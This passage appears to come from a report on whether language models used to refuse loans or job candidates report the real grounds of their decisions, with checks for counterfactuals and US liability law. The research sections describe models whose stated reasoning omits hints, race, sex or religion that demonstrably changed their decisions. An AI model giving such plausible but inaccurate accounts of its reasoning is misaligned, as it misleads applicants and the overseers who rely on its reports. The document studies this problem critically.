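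None of their three tasks had an official rule. The models had to estimate facts about the world, while a lender can write its policy into the prompt. If the prompt contained our points rule, a good model could calculate the $55,000. In the study of benefit refusals described earlier, access to the rules helped a great deal. But if a lender's policy is precise enough for this, ordinary software could apply it more cheaply and compute the counterfactual too. The results of Mayne and colleagues are more relevant to a lender that asks a model for an overall judgement of an application.

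Hiring is further from these tasks because résumés are free text, so nobody can say for certain which change is the smallest. Even validity is less clear-cut. To test "We would have interviewed you if you'd had a forklift licence", an employer has to add the licence to the résumé, perhaps as a line under "Qualifications" or as part of a job description. The model might invite the candidate with one version and reject her with the other.

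The test by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is the closest of these to actual refusals because its 70 decisions include loans. But the decisions are short, hypothetical scenarios, and the study did not measure how far the models overshot. When asked freely, five of the seven models gave valid counterfactuals 84% to 90% of the time, and the other two did so less than 40% of the time. If the better rates held for real applicants, a lender that sent 1,000 unchecked counterfactuals would send 100 to 160 false ones.

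## Whether models report the real grounds of their decisions

Refusal notices mostly contain reasons rather than counterfactuals, so a lender might try to avoid false counterfactuals by asking its language model only why it refused someone. That answer can also be wrong, and the error is harder to catch. A claim that the model would have approved the applicant at an income of $55,000 can be checked by running the model at that income, but "We refused you because of your short employment history" doesn't specify a changed application to test.

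Researchers can test whether a model reports a real influence on its decision without knowing what else influenced it. They change one thing in the input, see whether the decision changes, and then check whether the model's stated reasons mention what they changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of a model judging a story about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the judgement, a faithful explanation of the new judgement should mention the secrecy.

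The test is better at showing that a factor mattered than that it didn't. If changing the name on an application reverses a refusal, the name mattered. But a missed payment may have mattered even if removing it doesn't reverse the refusal, as it did for our applicant, who lost ten points for it.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for example by adding a remark that the user thought a wrong answer was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the remark. Another task asked ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and gave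 weak evidence, such as what each person was doing. The models could cite this evidence to justify a choice that followed a stereotype.

Those models are long out of date, but later ones did similar things. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. It cited traits or skills in 85% of its explanations, age in 62% and sex in none. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. It still never mentioned sex, and in one explanation it now counted her age in her favour as a sign of experience.

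Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they measured how much the model's answers shifted when they changed or removed it, and how often the model's explanations implied that the fact mattered. The score is the correlation between these two measures, so 1 means that the explanations emphasise exactly the facts that had the most effect, and 0 means no relationship. They used 30 of the questions about social groups and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version of a question.

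| Model | Social groups | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

These scores are rough because they are based on so few questions. GPT-4o's 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86, so the weakest model's lead may be due to chance.

One medical case shows what a low score could mean for a refusal notice. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32 on the researchers' scale, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A credit notice with the same pattern would break Regulation B because it would leave out the principal reason, even though the model had used every factor listed.

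### Race and sex in simulated hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the most relevant test for refused job candidates. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Language models then decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

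With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and candidates of different races and sexes had almost the same chance of an interview. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by describing an actual employer, such as Meta or General Motors, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for identical résumés now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

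Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the bias, but not reliably. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash read Meta's description and answered only yes or no, the gap between Black and white candidates was 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason briefly first, but returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%.

Where the bias remained, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronoun had reversed the decision.

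In one of these pairs, which is printed in full, the candidate had about 20 years of technical experience, mostly in government and the military. Under the name "Tamika Williams", the candidate got an interview, and the stated reason was that the skills were transferable despite the government background. Under the name "Todd Baker", the candidate was rejected, and the stated reasons included "primarily government/military experience". Both versions of the reasoning included the point that the résumé's format could be better, but it was a reason for rejection only in Todd's.

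An employer could put the reasons given for rejecting Todd in a rejection letter without anyone suspecting a problem. A counterfactual about his lack of experience at technology companies could be true and still hide the problem just as well.

Removing names doesn't solve this. When résumés were anonymous but listed membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Editing the model's internal representations of race and sex while it ran did work, bringing the gaps below 2.5 points, but an employer can do this only with a model whose internals it can access.

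The experiment used no detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two sexes. Its models are more than a year old, and the size or direction of the bias may differ in current ones.

### Loan applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences without deciding in advance what they would be. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. Software then produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compared the tested model's decisions. A factor counted as unstated if the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where changing it reversed the decision.

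The study tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications. The table shows the largest unstated effect of each kind on loan approvals.

| Change to the application | Model | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
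| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

In one pair of applications, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude's decision from refusal to approval. In its reasoning, Claude treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the application, but as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. The CFPB's checklist includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", so a lender could have ticked that box for the refused applicant and believed it was the real reason.

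These effects are small enough that most notices would be unaffected. If a model approves 50% of applications from women and 47% of identical ones from men, it refuses 530 out of 1,000 men, about 30 of whom would have got the loan as women. Sex made the difference for roughly 6% of the refused men, and their notices would give some other reason. The other 94% may have received accurate reasons, but none of the refused men can tell whether sex made the difference in his case.

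Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, though, Grok tended to note such details and call them irrelevant to underwriting. The test counts that as mentioning the factor, so a model can pass while denying the influence of a factor that did affect its decision.

A stated reason that hides discrimination is more serious than an ordinary mistake about, say, length of employment, because notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of the applicant's religion has to write down some other reason. The officer may know that reason is false, and may hesitate or be caught. A language model can produce an acceptable reason without anybody at the lender knowing that religion played a part. The notice also gives the applicant no starting point for proving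 intent, which Regulation B now requires her to do.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

There is a serious case on the other side. These experiments mostly look for situations in which explanations fail, so they may give too bleak a picture of ordinary explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations are useful. (Harry Mayne also led the study that found models bad at naming the smallest change that would reverse their answer.)

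One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as income, heart disease and whether employees might quit. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. If the explanation raised their accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

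The explanations helped for every model, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models were drawing on some knowledge of themselves. Larger models explained themselves better in the Qwen family, as they did in Kalyvas and colleagues' tests of counterfactuals, but there was no clear pattern by size among commercial models.

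Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In the income task, this happened more often when the second case changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. That is mildly reassuring, but it may not hold for hiring, where models have probably been trained not to give race or sex as a reason.

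Explanations that are informative on average can still be unfit for a notice, which has to be accurate for the person who receives it.

#### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied the weight a model gives to each factor, which is closer to principal reasons. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five respects, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character random weights, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed those weights, without showing the models the weights themselves.

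The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had really used, and asked the model in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and versions without the training did hardly better than chance. After the researchers also trained the models on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for choices where the researchers had not taught the models any weights.

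This is the strongest evidence that a model could help a lender write its reasons, but with a correlation of 0.75 across hundreds of weights, the model could still put the wrong factor first on a particular application. Even perfect weights wouldn't be enough to identify the principal reasons, because the ranking also depends on the comparison group. And to check the reports, the lender would have to estimate the weights from the model's decisions, and it could then use those estimates directly.

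#### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

Several studies compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the same facts about it. If the model predicts itself better, it may have access to something the second model lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict simple properties of answers they would give, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. After training, Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

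Models lost their advantage in predicting themselves when asked whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, which was the question closest to a refusal notice. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write.

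*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two were trained differently, not because it introspects. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, although they favour the view that models have special access to their own internals. When they trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, its close relative Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself.

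Their results on hints were much better than Binder and colleagues'. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training, Qwen was completely right 8.9% of the time, mostly because it rarely reported that the hint had mattered. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time, and a Llama model with the same training was right 58.1% of the time. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) adds that a model trained to explain another model's behaviour can end up describing its own behaviour more accurately than the other's. That could help a lender whose model changes after training.

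But a hint is a single, known influence, always in the same place. Karvonen and colleagues trained similar versions of Qwen and Llama on the varied behaviour they had found in real conversations, and the outside model predicted this behaviour as well as the model itself did. When they trained models to explain their behaviour freely, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. None of the three tools they tested for reading a model's internal activity improved predictions of whether an edit would change the model's behaviour.

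Training can make models better at reporting what influenced them, at least on narrow tasks. But nobody in these studies trained a model on credit refusals and measured whether it named the principal reasons. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings such reports must always be validated with more rigorous methods.

### People misreport their reasons too

A lender could reply that its loan officers are no better at reporting the real grounds of their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none volunteered that position had mattered.

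Audit studies suggest that recruiters are also influenced by factors they wouldn't mention in a rejection letter. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. The employers didn't have to explain their decisions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have given false reasons.

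In the best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues cite, the weights people reported correlated at about 0.80 with the weights they used, not far above the 0.75 for the models the team trained. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and neither figure comes from loan officers. Still, it would be unfair to reject a model's reasons only because they are imperfect if the alternative is an underwriter whose reasons nobody has tested.

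Regulation B's accuracy rule applies to reasons given by people as well as by models. Inaccurate reasons from people go unchallenged because they are hard to expose, but that doesn't make them lawful, so it doesn't justify accepting inaccurate reasons from models.

False reasons that people give for their decisions are hard to expose because nobody can repeat the decision. A loan officer who sees the same file again under another name will remember it or guess that it is a test. Audit studies avoid this by testing many employers, but they can only show a general pattern, not why a particular candidate heard nothing. A lender can repeatedly give its model the same application with one fact changed, and the model will have no memory of earlier attempts. The lender therefore has much less excuse for sending a reason it has never tested.

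Running the model again is an imperfect remedy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single repeat proves little. The lender also needs the version that made the decision, and someone has to think of the right change to try. Using an automated search, Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. When they planted 40 secret biases to test the method, it detected 34. A lender could use such a search to find many of the hidden influences on its refusals, but it could not promise an individual applicant that her notice left nothing out.

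## Checking a self-generated counterfactual before it is sent

A language model is often wrong about its own decisions, but a lender can test what it writes by running it on the changed application. Suppose our lender has replaced its points rule with a language model that, unknown to the lender, nearly always decides as the rule would. The model refuses the applicant and, when asked for a counterfactual, writes, "With an income of $90,000, we would have approved you." Before sending that sentence, the lender could check it in six steps:

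1. Save the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and everything it read about her. Otherwise, later runs may test a different decision-maker.
2. Run the original application again, and then the version with the higher income, each in a new conversation. This shows whether the decision changes at all.
3. Repeat both runs to see how reliably it changes.
4. Search for a smaller change that also works, in case $90,000 is far more than she needs.
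5. Rank the factors that counted against her. This shows whether the counterfactual names a principal reason.
6. Log every run, including failures, so that an auditor or a court can repeat the check.

### Changing one fact in a real file

The second step is harder than it sounds because her income may appear on the form, on a payslip and in a letter from her employer. If the lender changes only the form, it tests how the model responds to conflicting income figures.

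Her debt ratio raises the same problem, because it would fall as her income rose. If the file lists her debt payments as well as the ratio, the lender can't raise her income and leave both unchanged. It has to choose which figure to hold fixed, and the letter has to describe the case the lender actually tested.

The lender reruns the original application because language models can answer the same question differently each time. This can happen even with the temperature set to zero, partly because a provider's computers process many customers' requests together. If the model refuses the unchanged application in only 12 of 20 runs, the refusal was largely due to chance, and a counterfactual would make it seem more precise than it was. The lender should probably reconsider the application instead of explaining the refusal.

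### How many repeats are enough

Suppose the model approves the changed application in all 20 runs. If its true approval rate were 86%, the chance of 20 approvals in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, and at any lower rate the chance would be smaller. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at least about 86%. In general, if all n runs end in approval, the 95% lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/n.

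| Runs, all of them approvals | 95% lower bound on the approval rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single run is therefore enough to check a fixed formula, but it shows very little about a model whose decisions vary between runs. If one of the 20 runs ends in refusal, the bound falls to about 78%.

Twenty runs are still very good at catching bad counterfactuals. If the model approves a changed application only half the time, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is about one in a million.

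The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the lender decided in advance how many to do. It covers only random variation between runs on the same text, so 20 runs of one version of a résumé don't show how the model would treat the same facts worded differently.

### Finding a smaller change

The $90,000 statement passes these tests, so the lender now looks for a lower income at which the model also approves. The quickest way is bisection, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that can't contain the answer. The model refuses at $42,000 and approves at $90,000, so the lender searches between those incomes in steps of $1,000.

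| Income tested | Points under the hidden rule | Result | Where the lowest approved income must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $66,000 | 71 | Approval | $43,000 to $66,000 |
| $54,000 | 59 | Refusal | $55,000 to $66,000 |
| $60,000 | 65 | Approval | $55,000 to $60,000 |
| $57,000 | 62 | Approval | $55,000 to $57,000 |
| $56,000 | 61 | Approval | $55,000 or $56,000 |
| $55,000 | 60 | Approval | $55,000 |

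Six queries are enough because each one roughly halves the 48 possible answers. But the method assumes that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Credit models can violate this assumption. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant whose income had to fall before the model would approve the application. Without this assumption, the lender would also have to test the other 11 incomes between $43,000 and $53,000.

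Bisection also assumes that each answer is reliable, and a language model is likely to be least consistent near its decision boundary. If the model happened to approve the application in the single run at $54,000, the search would never test a higher figure and would end on one that is too low. A sensible compromise is to search with single runs, then run the model 20 more times at the final figure and 20 times at the figure just below it. With 20 reruns of the original application, the total is 66 runs per refusal, or $1.32 at two cents a run. If the model approves at $55,000 in only 12 of the 20 runs and at $57,000 in all of them, the lender should put $57,000 in the letter, even though it is further from the boundary.

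The final runs have to be new because testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Suppose a lender tries ten changes, each of which leads to approval 86% of the time. Each has a 5% chance of getting 20 straight approvals, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

These checks establish the smallest change in income that would reverse the decision. They don't show whether a different change would be smaller or easier for her, which depends on the distance measure and her circumstances.

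### Ranking the factors

Regulation B requires principal reasons, so the lender also has to find out what counted most against her. Recall that the average applicant who just passes has an income of $45,000, a debt ratio of 40% and 0.4 missed payments. The lender could replace her figures with these, one or more at a time, and see when the decision changes. (A real test would use actual applicants who just passed, since nobody has 0.4 missed payments.)

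This fails if the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse". Replacing any one or two of her figures still leads to refusal, since the best pair brings her to only 58 points. Replacing all three brings her to 61, which is enough for approval. Shapley values calculated from these decisions therefore give each factor a third of the responsibility, even though her shortfall on missed payments is twice her shortfall on income under the hidden points rule.

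To get a ranking, the lender needs a graded output that the decision depends on, such as a risk score or the probability that the model assigns to the word "approve". A score that the model generates after it refuses would be another self-explanation.

A graded output would show that the $55,000 statement is valid but names the least important of the three factors, so it can't replace the principal reasons.

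### Auditing a sample of letters

A lender can also check a random sample of its finished letters more thoroughly. If 300 letters contain no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a sample has no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

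A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could still be sending nearly 1,000 of them false letters, even if a sample of 300 letters contains no errors. The sample provides much weaker evidence about small groups. If only 30 of the 300 letters went to applicants over 65, the error rate for that group could be almost 10%.

The auditor must do more than repeat the lender's runs. If the lender's software always fails to change the payslip, an auditor who uses the same software will miss the error.

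### What the reruns leave open

Approval at $55,000 doesn't show that the applicant's sex was irrelevant, because the model might have approved a man at $50,000. The lender can test this by changing her name and pronouns and running the application another 20 times. If the model refuses every time, her sex, as signalled by her name and pronouns, probably didn't decide the outcome, though it may still have counted against her, as the missed payment did. The lender would have to test other possible signals of a protected trait, such as her college or street, separately.

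Rerunning the model also can't show what an underwriter would have done after reading a different recommendation. Past records help a little, but if underwriters approved 90% of the applications that the model recommended approving, they still refused one in ten. An accurate letter would therefore say "our system would have recommended approval" rather than "we would have approved you".

### Is it still the model's own explanation?

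Once the lender tests the model's suggestions and keeps one that works, the counterfactual is one found by search, using a candidate from the language model, and is no longer self-generated. This is true even if the first suggestion passes and the lender sends it unchanged, because the reason to believe the counterfactual is now that it passed the test.

In our example, the model contributed almost nothing. It named income but gave a figure $35,000 too high, and the bisection found the correct one. A short program that tried each field on the form in turn would have found the same answer. The model's suggestions are more useful for free text, where there is no list of fields to try, and for proposing changes that make sense together, as in Tabei's system.

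Checking a counterfactual before sending it can show whether it is valid, meaning that the change it describes would reverse the decision, even if the model predicts its own behavior poorly. Checking helps less with identifying the principal reasons for a refusal, because the lender has to rank the reasons separately and the model's own account contributes little to that ranking.

### Using a simpler model to decide

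A lender could avoid most of this work by using an interpretable scoring model to make the decision and the language model only to write the letter. Only errors of wording would then remain, and the lender can check every letter for them instead of a sample. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens proposed a way to automate this check in 2024. A second language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and software compares these with the computed ones. The second model can also make mistakes, but the lender can at least use mismatches to choose which letters a person should read.

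The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions based on well-structured data, interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. If she is right about credit files, a lender loses little accuracy by using an interpretable model. The usual objection is that simple models predict less well. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies financial technology, argues in a factsheet that machine learning can pick up patterns in borrowers' data that traditional statistical models miss, which can mean fewer mistaken refusals and fewer bad loans. An applicant might reasonably prefer a loan from a complicated model to an excellent explanation from a simple one. But the factsheet compares machine learning with older statistical models, so it doesn't show that a language model would do better than either.

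Employers have a harder choice because résumés are unstructured text. One compromise is to have the language model extract facts, such as years of experience and licences, and then apply a written rule to them to make the decision. The model may misread a résumé, but the employer can show the candidate the extracted facts, which she can correct more easily than she could dispute an overall assessment.

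Another alternative is to train a model to decide and explain at the same time. CounterNet, which Guo, Nguyen and Yadav presented in 2023, is a neural network with one part that predicts the outcome and another that produces a counterfactual for it. Training penalises the network for three things:

- predictions that differ from the true outcomes in the training data
- counterfactuals that fail to reverse the network's own prediction
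- counterfactuals that are far from the original case.

Ordinary language model training usually has no equivalent of the second penalty. Guo and colleagues reported that CounterNet consistently produced 100% valid counterfactuals on their datasets, about three times as fast as the best existing methods. But CounterNet works on tables of data, and a lender can't add it to a rented language model. A lender would still want to run each counterfactual through the model once, which takes almost no computation, and would still have to find the principal reasons another way.

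### What bank supervisors expect

Since the CFPB withdrew its footnote on validating explanations, the most relevant federal guidance comes from bank supervisors, who examine how banks control the risks of their models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026) and also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

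According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should validate models, including those bought from vendors, in proportion to their complexity and importance, usually before first use. But the guidance excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a scorecard fitted to a bank's loan records but not a language model used to refuse the same applicants, even though the language model is much harder to validate. The guidance is also not binding, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it.

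The president of the American Bankers Association called the updates "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An article in American Banker criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses that term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC (2026) notes that it is most applicable to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may call for more human oversight and independent validation, however simple or sophisticated the technology. Refusing loans would presumably count as a use with fairly serious consequences.

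Judging by the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), several parts of the OCC's framework fit the checks described here. Banks may adapt their validation to models that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating, and these are the reasons to repeat runs and save the model version. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, so a bank could not dismiss a 1% rate of false letters because the average letter is fine. According to the framework, AI also leaves a bank's legal duties unchanged but can make outcomes harder to explain.

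Almost all of this is phrased as something a bank "may" do, and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. It may still be influential, because banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. But the OCC does not supervise employers, insurers or nonbank lenders.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2025 that rules on model risk might need updating because AI methods are hard to explain, Banking Dive reported. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported on a warning from the Federal Reserve, which it linked to Barr, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Rerunning an application with a better rental history would show whether the record mattered to the model, but not whether it was standing in for race. To find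 that out, the lender would have to compare results across many applicants.

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in an August response to members of Congress that excluding generative AI from the April guidance left banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems themselves. It wanted the agencies to reverse the exclusion and enforce the existing duty to give specific, accurate reasons.

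According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group also objected that the November framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and omits the principle that a bank's board is ultimately responsible. Both objections seem somewhat overstated, because the framework mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes and suggests that boards and senior managers assign responsibility for AI. But it only suggests these things, so the group is right that a bank can largely decide for itself how much to check.

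Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add little to applicants' legal rights, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles refused applicants to reasons. Independent audits would add more, because applicants can't rerun the lender's model to check the reasons they are given. Unless an examiner or auditor does so, only the lender will know whether its letters are true.

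## Who is liable when a stated counterfactual is false

An applicant is most likely to find out that her refusal letter was false by acting on it. Suppose our lender asks its language model why it refused her and sends her the unchecked answer as the only explanation: "With no missed payment, we would have approved you." As before, the missed payment is a credit bureau's mistake. She spends two months getting the bureau to remove it, and the lender then refuses her again.

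In the meantime she turned down another lender's offer of $12,000 over three years at 11%, because our lender had advertised a lower rate. The best rate she can now find is 14%. That costs her about $17 more a month, or $620 over the life of the loan.

She might have claims against both the lender and the company that supplied the model. No court seems to have ruled yet on a counterfactual that a language model wrote, so it is usually unclear how even settled legal rules apply to her letter.

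### Suing the lender over the notice

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, a lender that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B is liable for the applicant's actual damages and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. The applicant has five years to sue, and if she wins, the lender also pays her costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Without that provision, hardly anyone would sue over a sum as small as $620.

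It is less clear that the letter violated anything, because the lender can argue that it named a real factor and that only the optional statement was false. Her better argument is probably that the letter was incomplete, since it left out her income and debt ratio. The omission also helps explain her loss, because a letter listing all three factors would have given her reason to doubt that a clean record was enough, and she might have taken the 11% loan.

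Courts have allowed punitive damages even without actual damages where a lender recklessly disregarded the law. In setting the amount, a court considers how often the lender broke the rules, how many people it affected, how far it acted intentionally and other factors listed in the Act (reproduced by FindLaw). Sending one unchecked letter may be careless, but continuing to send unchecked letters after the lender's own audit has found false ones would look reckless.

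The Act weakens a lender's incentive to check its counterfactuals by capping punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 10% of its unchecked counterfactuals are false. The 10,000 people who received false ones could get at most $50 each in punitive damages. Checking every letter at $1.32 would cost the lender $132,000. If it cared only about punitive damages, checking would save it money only if the chance of paying the full $500,000 was above 26%. The lender also risks actual damages, which have no cap, as well as legal fees and action by regulators.

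She also has to prove that the counterfactual was false. The second refusal doesn't prove this, because the lender may have changed its model since the first. She would need someone to rerun her first application, without the missed payment, on the old version. The Act doesn't bar a court from ordering a lender to disclose its credit standards, which should help. But Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for only 25 months, and it doesn't mention model versions. If she sues in the fourth year, the records and model needed for the test may no longer exist.

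### Good faith and inadvertent error

A lender is not liable for what it does in good faith and in conformity with an official rule or interpretation, even if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later rescinds the rule or interpretation. According to the CFPB, this protection covers its official commentary on Regulation B. A lender that picks its principal reasons with one of the two accepted methods can rely on the protection.

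The defence hardly helps our lender. Even if the lender honestly believed the model, its letter must also have conformed to an official interpretation. No official interpretation approves unchecked explanations from a model, and the existing ones require accurate reasons. A cautious lender could ask the CFPB for an official interpretation on self-generated counterfactuals, but the CFPB can decline and normally publishes such interpretations for comment first.

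Under the second defence, a mistake in a notice does not violate Regulation B if it results from an "inadvertent error". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's definition covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors. The lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors".

The lender could argue that a false counterfactual is an electronic error because its model in effect miscalculated when it wrongly predicted that the applicant would pass. The official examples of electronic errors include calculation errors and computer malfunctions, and the list is open-ended. But a malfunction is a departure from how a machine normally works, and language models working normally often produce false statements about their own decision boundaries, as Mayne and colleagues found.

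A court could leave that question open, because the requirement of reasonable procedures seems likely to decide most cases. Suppose two lenders each send the false letter. The first reruns the model on every changed application and audits a sample of letters, but this time its software failed to remove the missed payment from a second document in the file. That lender has a good defence. The second sent whatever the model wrote. It has no procedure to point to, except perhaps an instruction in the prompt to be accurate, and false letters were a foreseeable result.

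Under Regulation B, an error of legal judgment never qualifies as an inadvertent error. If the second lender's lawyers had decided that a model's own account satisfied the regulation, that would be an error of legal judgment, even if nobody intended to mislead anyone.

A lender must also correct an inadvertent error in a notice as soon as possible after discovering it. If an audit finds one false letter caused by the forgotten document, the sensible reading is that the lender should look for others with the same fault. A lender that never checks its letters will rarely find errors to correct, but it will struggle to show that it had reasonable procedures.

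### The Fair Credit Reporting Act and concrete harm

The missed payment came from a credit report, so the lender also owed her a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Most courts read a 2003 amendment as barring private suits over these notices, which leaves enforcement to regulators. Even if she could sue, the false sentence probably didn't violate the FCRA, because the required notice is about the report and its source. She may have a claim against the credit bureau for wrongly recording a missed payment, but the bureau isn't responsible for what the lender wrote.

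A job candidate can still sue an employer that rejected her without first sending her the background report, because the duty to send it is in a part of the Act that the 2003 amendment didn't affect. If the employer breaks that duty wilfully or recklessly, she can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss. This claim doesn't help a candidate who received the report but was given a false explanation.

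Insurance applicants are also barred from suing over FCRA notices. Under state underwriting laws such as California's, an applicant can generally ask a court to order the insurer to give proper reasons, but not to award damages for the insurer's failure to give them.

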